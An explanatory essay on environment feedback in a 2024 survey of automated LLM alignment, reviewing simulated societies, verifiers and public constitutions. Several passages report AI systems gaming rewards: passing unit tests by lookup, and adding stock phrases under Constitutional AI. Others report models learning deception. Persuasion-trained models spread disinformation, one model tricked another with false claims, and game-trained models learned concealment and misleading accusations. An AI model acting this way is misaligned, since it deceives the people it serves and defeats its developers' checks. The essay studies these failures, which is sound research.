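# Environment feedback in Boxi Cao's survey of automated alignment

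## What the survey says and why it looks to environments

Environment feedback is one way of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to behave as people want. The grade for each answer comes from the model's surroundings rather than from a person or a second model. It can be an error message when the model's code crashes, the reactions of other characters in a simulated conversation, a robot's success or failure at picking up a cup, or a rule that members of the public have agreed on. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) surveys "automated alignment", its name for aligning models with as little human intervention as possible. It sorts methods into four categories, including environment feedback, by the source of their alignment signal, which is any information during training that indicates which behaviour people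 want.

Thirteen people wrote the survey. Three of them, Boxi Cao, Keming Lu and Xinyu Lu, contributed equally, so its claims are not Cao's alone. Most of the thirteen worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Keming Lu and Bowen Yu worked at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Cao and colleagues posted the survey to the preprint server arXiv on 3 June 2024 and revised it on 17 July and 3 September. Cao, then a doctoral student at the academy's Institute of Software, announced it as the first survey of automated alignment. The same laboratory has continued to use the term, and Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a software toolkit around it in *AUTOALIGN*.

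### How developers train a model that can already predict text

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates how limited this training is by itself. He gave Llama 3.1 405B, before any further training, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with Jeb Bush, John McCain and a series of calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text.

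Alignment usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write questions with good answers. The model is still trained to predict text, but only on these pairs, until it answers questions instead of continuing them.

The next stage needs preference data, which consists of prompts, two or more answers to each, and a person's judgment of which answer is better. A reward model, itself usually a language model, is trained on these judgments to score answers. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores, $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning, the model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting too far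 from the starting model because, as Lambert puts it, the reward is "at best a proxy objective". The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A newer method drops the reward model and rewards answers that pass a check, such as a unit test or a comparison with the known solution to a mathematics problem. Lambert's group named it "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in the autumn of 2024, a few months after the survey appeared. DeepSeek's R1 made the method famous, though only about 5% of the model's computing went to post-training. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning has since accounted for a growing share of the computing used to develop leading models.

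### Four categories, and four kinds of environment

In Cao and colleagues' first category, inductive bias, a model improves using signals from itself, for instance by answering a question many times and training on the answers that agree. In behaviour imitation, one model copies the outputs of another. In model feedback, a separate model, such as a reward model, grades the answers. Environment feedback takes the signal from an existing environment "instead of a trained model".

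The survey divides environments into four kinds. In social interaction, language models play people who talk to one another, and researchers collect training data from these interactions; Stable Alignment is the leading example. "Human shared-values" is the survey's label for norms, rules and principles that researchers gather from groups of people, as Anthropic did in Collective Constitutional AI. Execution feedback is the result of running a model's code or tool call, such as the unit-test results that CodeRL used to train a code-writing model. An embodied environment is a physical or simulated space in which a model acts and receives a reward for reaching a goal.

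### Why not simply hire more people?

The first argument for automation is cost. Supervised fine-tuning needs people to write good answers, and preference training needs people to compare them. Both jobs demand care, so enlarging the dataset is expensive. A rich company could keep paying, so Cao and colleagues add two claims about ability. As models approach and then pass human skill, they learn less and less from an ordinary annotator's examples, and developers must hire more expensive experts for a smaller benefit. People also become worse at judging the answers, so their preferences stop reflecting what they need. Training therefore needs a signal that stays informative however good the model gets.

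The claim about judging matters most to the argument, because a developer can do without human-written examples much more easily than without a way to tell good answers from bad. But Cao and colleagues cite nothing to support it, while for the decline in writing they cite several studies in which models produced better data than ordinary annotators.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) provide a partial test in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and kept only votes on models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes that called both answers bad averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters grew harsher over time, and new voters started out harsher. But in 2024 the stronger model of each pair kept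 winning the same share of the decisive votes. If voters had lost the ability to tell answers apart, that share would have fallen towards one half.

So people's comparisons held steady while their sense of what is good enough shifted, and an "acceptable" rating from 2023 does not mean the same thing a year later. That is a problem for human labels, but a different one from the problem in the survey. Chen and colleagues held the models fixed, whereas Cao and colleagues worry about models that keep improving. A visitor who can rank two chatbots from 2023 may be unable to compare two long proofs. The votes are evidence against a general decline in human judgement, but they do not settle whether people can keep judging models as the models improve.

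If the harder claim is true, there must still be a reason to turn to environments rather than to one of the other categories. Cao and colleagues don't compare the categories directly, but their chapters on models that judge provide material for a comparison. They write that the quality of the reward model limits how good the final model can be, and a reward model usually learns from human preferences, so using one moves the human bottleneck without removing it. Language models that act as judges favour answers in a certain position, longer answers, and answers like their own. By contrast, whether a program crashes doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it, even when its author is cleverer than every available judge.

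Cao et al. make modest claims for environments, and they make them separately for each kind. Simulated societies let researchers gather signals "with more scalability". A written norm covers many cases, while a label covers a single answer, but they warn that projects of this sort had involved thousands of people at most and might meet unforeseen trouble with hundreds of thousands. Execution feedback "helps to reduce the reliance on human feedback", which is a claim about saving labour. For embodied environments they hardly mention scale, and the benefit they name is that feedback can bring a model's common sense into line with the physical world. They describe the category as a whole as an "essential supplement" to other signals, and reserve the phrase "one of the most promising directions" for inductive bias. They do not measure how a model changes as the amount of environment feedback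 grows.

Cao and colleagues write that human oversight "remains crucial" even as systems gain autonomy. Alibaba's practice in the summer of 2024 looked similar. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* cites the survey for the goal of "scalable alignment with minimal human annotation". For coding tasks, Alibaba's engineers had models write both solutions and test cases, then ran the solutions against the tests. For safety and values, they compiled principles and had models write answers that followed or violated them. People still ranked answers by preference and corrected by hand the list of topics from which the engineers chose instructions.

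### Two definitions that change the argument

A footnote in the survey defines alignment as "the post training process rather than steering the models". Many readers will expect the word to mean bringing a model's behaviour into line with human intentions and values, which is the usual sense and the one used in the survey's own introduction. Under the footnote's definition, a model that learns to write better code has become better aligned, regardless of how it uses that skill.

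A higher pass rate on unit tests is a success for automated alignment in the wide sense, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model is honest. The scaling argument is also weaker for values than for programming. A model might write code that no annotator can follow, but it is much less clear how a model could surpass people on a question about what people value, since they are the standard. The argument still has some force there because people can fail to foresee what an answer would lead to. Under the wide definition, the strong case about programming can make the weaker case about values seem stronger than it is.

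The phrase "instead of a trained model" is also a problem, because it describes some kinds of environment feedback better than others. It mostly fits execution feedback, since a compiler is not a trained model, although CodeRL used test results to train a critic model that then guided the code-writing model. It fits simulated societies badly, because their members are language models. Public consultation begins with people, but a language model usually judges whether an answer complies with the resulting rules. In two of the four kinds, then, the judgement that reaches the model in training has passed through another trained model, so the distinction from model feedback is less clear than the definition suggests.

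### Supply and fidelity

"Scalable" can conflate two properties of a signal, supply and fidelity. Supply covers how much of the signal a developer can get, at what cost, and whether it still separates good answers from bad once the model is very capable. Fidelity is how closely a high score tracks what people want. A compiler can check enormous numbers of programs at little cost, but it checks only whether they compile.

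Low fidelity makes reward hacking possible, which is earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points and never completes the race. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the idea using $r^*$ for what the developers want and $\tilde{r}$ for the reward that training uses. The difference, $\Delta = r^* - \tilde{r}$, is the "proxy gap". Reward hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards answers that raise $\tilde{r}$ and lower $r^*$.

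More training can make this worse. Early on, answers that earn a high reward are usually good. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual answers that the reward's designers didn't anticipate, and for those answers a high reward no longer goes with quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Unit tests can also be gamed, even though they don't depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose three tests check a function that sorts lists. A program that stores the three correct outputs and looks them up will pass every test without sorting anything. The tests can be run a million times with little compute, but the repeats reveal nothing more about whether the program can sort. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a reward compresses what people want, so quite different behaviours receive the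 same score. A flawed checker, for example, may not distinguish a valid proof from a fabricated one. They conclude that the source of the reward is not the core problem, since human raters, model judges and programs all leave a gap between the reward and what people want. That seems right as a warning against trusting tests because they are objective, but it does not follow that the gaps are equally large or equally easy for a model to exploit.

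How wide they are depends on the case, and four questions help determine it. Who or what supplies the judgement? What work do people still have to do? What limits the supply of signal? What can a model gain without doing what people want?

Ordinary RLHF is a baseline for comparison. Annotators judge some answers, and a reward model extends their judgement to answers they never saw. People have to keep ranking answers, so their time and expertise limit the process. Wang and colleagues point to an authoritative tone and tidy formatting as things a model can gain from, because annotators approved of them often enough for the reward model to pick them up.

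### From environments to verifiers

In November 2024, part of the same group returned to the problem in new terms. *Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Cao and Xinyu Lu, proposed "verifier engineering", which means improving models by building and combining automatic checkers. It has three stages. In the search stage, a model generates candidate answers to an instruction, either straight through or by branching at each step to explore several paths. In the verify stage, checkers assess the candidates in place of humans, whose judgement is too slow and costly to apply to every candidate during training. In the feedback stage, the results are used either to change the model's weights or to help it choose or revise an answer as it responds. RLHF is a special case in which a reward model is the only verifier.

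Guan and colleagues argue that no single verifier is enough, so a developer must combine several. Drawing on learning theory, they hope that many weak verifiers can together form a reliable one. This depends on the verifiers making different mistakes, because verifiers with a shared blind spot will all pass the same bad answer. They also cite a finding that the usual measures of a verifier's quality correlate only weakly with how well a model performs after training on it, which makes a good combination hard to recognise in advance. Still, some verifiers are very good. Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of formal logic, leaves little uncertainty except about whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

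The survey's table of verifiers has nine rows. Three are trained models: reward models that score whole answers, reward models that score single steps, and general language models. Cao and colleagues class the other six as programs: known correct answers, hand-written rules, code interpreters, tools, search engines and knowledge graphs. The table covers execution feedback well but has no row for simulated societies, public deliberation or embodied worlds.

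Two of these absences are easy to explain. A verifier has to take a candidate answer and return a verdict on it, as a code interpreter does. A public consultation returns a rule, which something else must then apply. A simulated society can return a verdict, but the characters who deliver it are language models, which already have a row.

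## Learning norms from simulated conversations: Stable Alignment

People learn much of what is acceptable by saying something, seeing how others react and adjusting. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a language model in a similar way. They argued that models normally learn in isolation and end up reciting safe answers, and that a cleverly worded request can get around this training. Their method, Stable Alignment, has language models discuss awkward questions in a simulated society, then trains a smaller model on the record of their discussions.

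### A society of a hundred agents

Liu and colleagues built three simulated societies, using the OpenAI models text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. Each society had 100 agents arranged on a 10 by 10 grid. Each agent was a language model with a memory of the questions it had answered and the feedback it had received. The researchers asked the societies 9,662 contested or risky questions, such as how to steal money from a cash register without getting caught.

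In each round, one agent receives a question. The software searches the agent's memory for a similar question and adds the old answer to the prompt, which keeps the agent's opinions consistent. The agent drafts an answer, and other randomly selected agents rate its alignment with "shared social values" from 1 to 7 and give their reasons. They also rate their engagement, meaning how much they would like to keep talking to the first agent. The first agent revises its draft based on this feedback and stores the new version in memory. ChatGPT, acting as an observer without a memory, rates the answer before and after the revision. The simulation stops when the product of the average alignment and engagement ratings no longer rises.

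Liu and colleagues used these records to build 169,000 training samples for three stages. In the imitation stage, the model sees several rated answers to one question and learns to prefer the best. In the self-critic stage, it learns to write comments explaining what is right or wrong with an answer. In the realignment stage, the prompt contains a bad answer, and the model must criticise it and produce a better one.

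### From ratings to a training loss

The self-critic stage is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The other two use a loss that takes account of how far apart the ratings are. For each question the model sees four answers. Let $r_i$ be the rating of answer $i$, and let $J_i$ be the usual fine-tuning loss on it, which is lower the more probable the model makes that answer. The loss is

$$J_{\text{CPO}} = J_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \max\{J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)M,\; 0\}.$$

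The first term trains the model to give the best answer, and the second penalizes it for leaving worse answers too probable. The constant $M$ converts a gap in ratings into a required gap in loss, and $\lambda$, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.2, weights the penalty.

Suppose the cash-register question gets two answers, with invented numbers throughout. Answer A declines and explains why, and is rated 6. Answer B gives instructions, and is rated 2. If $M$ is 0.5, the rating gap of 4 requires a loss gap of 2. If the model starts with a loss of 1.5 on A and 2.0 on B, the gap is only 0.5, so the penalty is $1.5 - 2.0 + 2 = 1.5$ and the total loss is $1.5 + 0.2 \times 1.5 = 1.8$. Training lowers the loss on A and raises the loss on B. Once they reach 1.0 and 3.2, the expression in brackets is negative, so the penalty is zero and only the ordinary loss on A remains. If B were a passable answer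 rated 5, the required gap would be just 0.5, which the starting losses already meet. A method that records only which answer is better would treat both versions of B the same way.

### What the scores showed in 2023

Liu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a version of Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA that already followed instructions. Training took about ten hours on eight GPUs. People then rated answers from 1 to 10 on HH, 200 questions from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and on HH-A, an adversarial version that adds a bad answer to each question. The rival methods used the same simulated training data. They included DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model, and an open-source version of RLHF.

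| Model | HH | HH-A |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, before this training | 5.49 | 2.52 |
| Open-source RLHF | 5.69 | 5.22 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation and self-critic | 6.56 | 6.59 |
| Stable Alignment, all three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 |

Coming this close to ChatGPT was a strong result for a small model in 2023. Nearly all of Stable Alignment's lead over DPO on ordinary questions comes from the realignment stage. Without it, Stable Alignment scores 6.56 and DPO 6.54. The elaborate loss seems to matter less than the examples of bad answers being corrected.

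The adversarial score needs more caution. The test attaches a bad answer to the question, and the realignment samples also put a bad answer in the prompt, so the third stage trains the model on the attack that the test uses. The rise from 6.59 to 8.23 is good evidence that the model learned to resist this attack, but much weaker evidence that it can resist other kinds.

### Is this an environment or a panel of models?

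In Stable Alignment, OpenAI's models write, criticise and revise the answers, ChatGPT provides the observer's ratings, and the questions come from a human-feedback dataset. Liu and colleagues describe their approach as training smaller models with "proper AI supervision from larger LMs". Under the survey's categories, much of the training signal is model feedback, and some of it is behaviour imitation.

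The norms came from the rating prompt, not from the discussions. The prompt defined shared social values by three criteria: an answer should be harmless, unbiased, and honest and helpful. The human evaluators later received the same criteria. The agents had no distinct characters. The prompt for a draft introduced each one by a number from 1 to 100, so agents in a society differed mainly in what they remembered.

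One reasonable reply is that the interaction adds something a single model would not have supplied. Liu and colleagues report that the model learned faster and better from their interaction data than from plain distillation from agents without memory. They also trained on data from a simulation with only one agent. Compared with that data, the full society accounted for most of the gain on toxic prompts but almost none of it on ordinary questions. On HH, one agent's data took Alpaca from 5.49 to 7.22, and the full society added 0.13. On a test of resistance to toxic prompts, where higher is better, the scores were 10.6 before training, 11.5 with one agent and 13.7 with the society.

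The agents' prior alignment training also mattered. Agents that had it reached higher ratings in fewer rounds, while replacing a 6.8-billion-parameter GPT-3 with the 175-billion version barely improved the ratings that a society reached. More conversation is easy to generate, but these results suggest that it mainly draws out norms the agents already have. People still had to write the questions and the criteria, and other people had already aligned OpenAI's models.

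Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated society assumes fixed norms, although real norms change, and that they ran their experiments only on English text. They add that publicly available models may mostly reflect mainstream judgements, so a society built from them could miss the views of underrepresented groups. Cao and colleagues also criticise the assumption of fixed norms and, more broadly, warn that simulations may fail to capture the complexity of the real world, where feedback is noisier and more ambiguous.

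### One model in every role, and a generous judge

*Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) aligns a model without a stronger teacher. In its system, MATRIX, one model drafts an answer and then simulates what would happen if the user acted on it. The model plays the user, the people affected, objects such as a bank, and a moderator that rejects impossible actions, decides who could know about each event and notes possible harms. It then reads a summary of the scene, criticises its draft and rewrites it. Pang and colleagues fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers so that it no longer needs the simulation. In 875 human ratings, their 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4 on alignment with human values.

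Pang and colleagues state that MATRIX creates no new knowledge and instead activates what the model has already learned about social norms. This plausibly explains why it works, since a model may have learned that a plan would hurt a neighbour and still not take the neighbour into account when answering. But the survey elsewhere calls a model improving through its own signals inductive bias. And if the model wrongly predicts how the neighbour would react, nothing in the simulated scene will correct it.

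*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4's ratings both to train a model and to test it. GPT-4 wrote social tasks, such as persuading a reluctant friend to join a trip, and rated from 0 to 10 how well each character achieved its goal. Mistral-7B, a small open model, learned first from GPT-4's successful conversations and then from its own. On the hard tasks, GPT-4 rated the trained model almost as high as itself (5.71 and 5.89), while human raters gave both lower scores and found a wider gap between them (4.29 and 5.25).

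GPT-4 overrated the trained model by 1.42 points and itself by 0.64. The gap between its scores and the human ones widened during training, as one would expect from optimising against an imperfect judge. Human raters also saw improvement over the original Mistral model, so the training did help, but GPT-4's ratings were not an accurate measure of how much.

### Do simulated people behave like people?

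Cao and colleagues list a study of simulated political debates among the works that build on this methodology, though the study is mostly a warning about it. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) gave models the life stories of 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. After each round of speeches, the agents privately rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. Some debates included a third agent whose only instruction was "You are an American", to indicate the model's own leaning.

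The partisans drifted towards that agent's position whether or not it was present. Republicans who talked only to other Republicans became more moderate, whereas like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other. Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model's leaning by fine-tuning it on 2,000 answers from one of its own partisan characters. The agents' views shifted with it, although their life stories stayed the same.

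This matters for Stable Alignment because agreement among a hundred copies of a model could reveal something about social values or just reflect the model's default opinion. The finding about like-minded groups may depend on the format, since *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) cites another experiment in which agents in a simulated social network did form echo chambers, especially when the network's algorithm encouraged it.

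### When a realistic audience rewards the wrong thing

A more lifelike simulation would not necessarily solve the problem. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The model being trained wrote two sales pitches for a real product, two campaign statements for a real candidate or two posts about a real news story. GPT-4o-mini played 20 different people, who each read both, commented and chose one. One version of the training used only the majority's choice, and a second also trained the model to predict the comments. GPT-4o then checked new messages against the source material for five kinds of harm.

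Harm rose in 9 of the 10 combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In the worst case, Qwen's social media posts won about 57.5% of contests against those of its untrained version, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The exception was Llama's posts, where disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches did almost no better with the audience, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Most of these rates are low, but the increases would still be noticeable across a million messages.

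El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases. The simulated customers had therefore matched real ones to some extent. This resemblance was part of why the simulation went wrong, because its customers chose between pitches, and an appealing false claim can win that choice. Cao and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that a simulation may be too unlike the world.

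In El and Zou's experiments, the audience never learned from the exchange. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models against each other in three two-player games where each player can gain by being selfish but both do better by cooperating. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In another, a private rock-paper-scissors hand decides whether a player values coins at 1 or 10, and the players exchange messages before proposing how to divide the coins. Under standard reinforcement learning, with each model maximising its own reward, every model family they tried learned to play greedily. A small Qwen model also learned to exploit the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was running with low reasoning effort. The Qwen model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this.

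Their remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes what the training reinforces. An advantage, $A$, measures how much better an action turned out than expected. Ordinary training weights player 1's action at time $t$ by its own advantage, $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment uses

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the other player's advantage, $\gamma$ discounts the more distant past and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. If player 1 has done well recently, the sum is positive and training favours actions that also help player 2. If player 1 has done badly, the sign flips. The result resembles tit-for-tat, which meets cooperation with cooperation and greed with greed.

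In the coin game, greedy agents earned 27.5 a round when playing each other, and Advantage Alignment agents earned 41.6. Against greedy opponents, Advantage Alignment agents earned 26.2, while agents trained to maximise the joint total earned 17.5. Training models together therefore need not make them selfish, but someone has to design the reward to prevent it. Advantage Alignment also needs access to the other player's rewards during training, and 2 of 8 runs still produced greedy agents. Piche and colleagues got it to work only on Qwen-2.5 models and tested only two-player games.

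### Social games with a checkable result

He, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the model judge from training in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They used party games such as Werewolves, in which a hidden minority tries to avoid detection and the rules decide who wins. Other models still play, but none of them grades the model being trained. This is closer to the survey's definition of environment feedback than Stable Alignment is.

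Qwen3-4B first learned from the winning turns of stronger models, then from the results of its own games. Its win rate against the larger Gemma-3-27B on the three training games rose from 33% to 57% after the first stage and 81% after the second. On three games outside the training set, it rose from 39% to 40% and then 54%. Extending training from 180 to 240 steps raised the win rate on the training games to 86% but lowered it on the other games to 45%, as the model settled into formulas that worked only on the games it knew. Although such games can supply endless results, training on them soon stopped improving general social skill.

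The model learned some desirable habits, such as citing evidence and coordinating votes with teammates. Although the reward always identified the winner correctly, the model also learned to deceive in ways that are harder to catch, including misleading others without stating anything refutable. After reinforcement learning, hidden players knowingly accused an innocent player in 34% of their speeches, up from 22%, and in 40% at 240 steps. Outright falsehoods became rarer. He and colleagues found a similar change outside the games, in dialogues where an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news. Between the end of imitation and step 240, outright falsification fell from 47% to 31% of dialogues, while concealment and equivocation rose from 27% to 45%. The rate of truthful answers did not change significantly.

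### A theory of socialization

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) offers a mathematical model of how an environment's rewards shape conduct. The model has a population of copies of one agent. In every generation, each copy either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%, and the rewarded choice is the same for all copies. Only copies that made that choice reproduce.

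A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. A population that does this dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, on average after five generations. Suppose instead that a share $f$ of the copies chooses the task and that each successful copy leaves $m$ descendants. The population grows by a factor of $mf$ in a task generation and $m(1-f)$ in a conduct generation, so its average logarithmic growth is

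$$\log m + 0.8\log f + 0.2\log(1-f).$$

This is highest at $f = 0.8$, where the copies divide in the same proportions as the rewards. With two descendants per successful copy, the population grows by about 21% a generation in the long run. An even split would produce no long-run growth. Yet a copy in the faster-growing population succeeds only 68% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$).

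Brennan and colleagues show that an agent that counts past rewards will converge on the environment's proportions, whatever they are. When the rewards reflect human judgements, they call this socialization. In a test environment that rewards only task completion, the same process produces an agent that always chooses the task. They conclude that a badly designed environment can socialize an agent towards undesirable behaviour "just as effectively" as a good one can towards desirable behaviour. This fits the experiments well, since in both the model moved towards what earned approval. Liu and colleagues' agents rewarded answers that met three sensible criteria, while El and Zou's audience rewarded whatever persuaded it.

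The theory also implies that good conduct can wear off. Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks in a simulated human environment and then in one that rewarded only the task. They measured how often the networks chose the task in situations where humans never reward it. A network that rehearsed its whole history chose the task with probability 0.12 after 21 exposures to each situation in the second environment. Networks that learned only from the newest observation chose it with probability above 0.97 after three or four exposures. A developer who teaches a model norms in a simulated society and then trains it on tasks alone might see a similar loss of good conduct.

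The exact 80/20 match depends on strict assumptions. If copies that break a rule still leave a tenth of the usual descendants, the best share choosing the task rises from 80% to about 89%. If each copy is judged independently, always choosing the task becomes optimal. Brennan and colleagues also assume that agents cannot manipulate whoever judges them, which rules out much of what He and colleagues' hidden players learned to do. Brennan's team has proposed testing the predictions on an open-weight language model.

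## Drawing rules from the public: Collective Constitutional AI

The survey's second kind of environment feedback, human shared-values, takes norms from people, whereas simulated societies mostly draw out norms that language models have already absorbed. Cao and colleagues include both "rules of thumb", single sentences about what people find acceptable in a situation, and constitutions, which list principles for a model's general behaviour.

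Rules of thumb fit poorly with the survey's claim that written norms scale better than labels. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) treats them as descriptions of what people expect of each other in everyday situations, and allows one person to hold several that conflict. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to chatbots, with 99,000 distinct rules for 38,000 pairs of a prompt and a reply. Each rule states a moral conviction that could explain why the reply seems acceptable or problematic. With more than two rules for every reply, writing them saves no labour over labelling the replies. The collection is more useful for its intended purpose of studying a chatbot's moral assumptions.

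### From a principle to a label

The scaling claim holds for constitutions. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a model to be harmless without human labels for harm. The researchers start with a model trained only to be helpful, using human feedback. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. The researchers use a standard prompt to have the model identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. They then prompt it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against hacking. The model revises each answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the revisions.

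The second stage produces preference labels. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt. Another model receives the conversation, one randomly drawn principle, and the two answers, marked A and B. Its probabilities for "A" and "B" become the label, so a probability of 0.8 for A is recorded as an 80% preference for A. A reward model learns from these labels, and the rest of the training follows ordinary RLHF.

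Sixteen principles yielded 182,831 comparisons in this way, or about 11,400 per principle. People still made 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness and wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm.

However, the principles affect training only through a model's interpretation of them. Bai and colleagues found that the model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that large models did about as well without the critiques. Overtrained models also added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. This is reward hacking, because the phrase earned a high reward whether or not it suited the conversation. Cao and colleagues discuss Constitutional AI under three of their four categories because the model criticises itself,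 a model supplies the labels, and people supply the principles, which are the only part that counts as environment feedback.

### A thousand Americans and a voting site

Bai and colleagues chose their principles ad hoc and wrote that a larger set of stakeholders should refine them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, tried this. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. It could not match them on race because its tools did not track it.

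The researchers admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because pilots without this filter attracted junk submissions. The sample therefore probably overrepresents people interested in AI. The researchers assumed that the filter did little harm because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having discussed generative AI and read news about it.

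Participants used Polis, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes as an open-source platform for online deliberation. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. They later removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not meet, which left 275 statements. Participants cast 38,252 votes.

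A simple majority was not enough for a statement to enter the constitution. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, then gave each statement $s$ a score for "group-aware consensus":

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

This multiplies together the estimated share of each group $g$ that agrees. Suppose 95% of the larger group (708 people) and 50% of the smaller one (386) support a statement. About 79% of all voters agree with it, but its score is only $0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.475$, far below the effective cut-off of 0.723. Either group could therefore block a statement, but a minority too small to form its own group could not. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to call the process a kind of rule by the majority.

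Where the groups disagreed, the constitution has no rule. One statement put the common good above individual rights, another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither was included. Huang and colleagues take the generally low polarisation as a sign that the public shares common ground on AI. That may be true of honesty and respect, but their method also filters out disputes. They left trade-offs between the included principles to the model.

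### One statement on its way into training

A participant proposed that "AI should be accessible for people with disabilities", and two other statements had much the same meaning. Three researchers separately merged such duplicates, then settled their differences by discussion. They turned the combined statement into an instruction to choose the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". This instruction became principle 14 of 75 in the public constitution.

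Suppose a user then asks for jokes about a colleague in a wheelchair. Answer A declines and answer B supplies the jokes. The labelling model receives both answers with principle 14. It gives A a probability of 0.9, which becomes the training label, and the participants never see how the model applied their sentence.

That example suits the principle unusually well. Following Bai and colleagues, the researchers used prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and they drew principles at random during training. So the labelling model would often have had to apply the disability principle to prompts like the wifi question, where the principle doesn't help. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have worked better.

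### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described behaviour the public wanted than behaviour it didn't. Anthropic's constitution drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and included limits on medical advice that had no close match in the public constitution.

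| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score from human raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score from human raters | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public model was no less capable. Huang and colleagues also call the models equivalent on harmlessness, although the difference was barely statistically significant in favour of Anthropic's constitution. The gap was small in practice: 22 Elo points, which means winning about 53% of comparisons. On BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. The drop was comparatively large for disability, which fits principle 14.

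However, the public model's answers to opinion survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give opinions more often, which would be consistent with its principles on impartiality. This is not necessarily a failure, since people may reasonably want a chatbot that doesn't share their politics.

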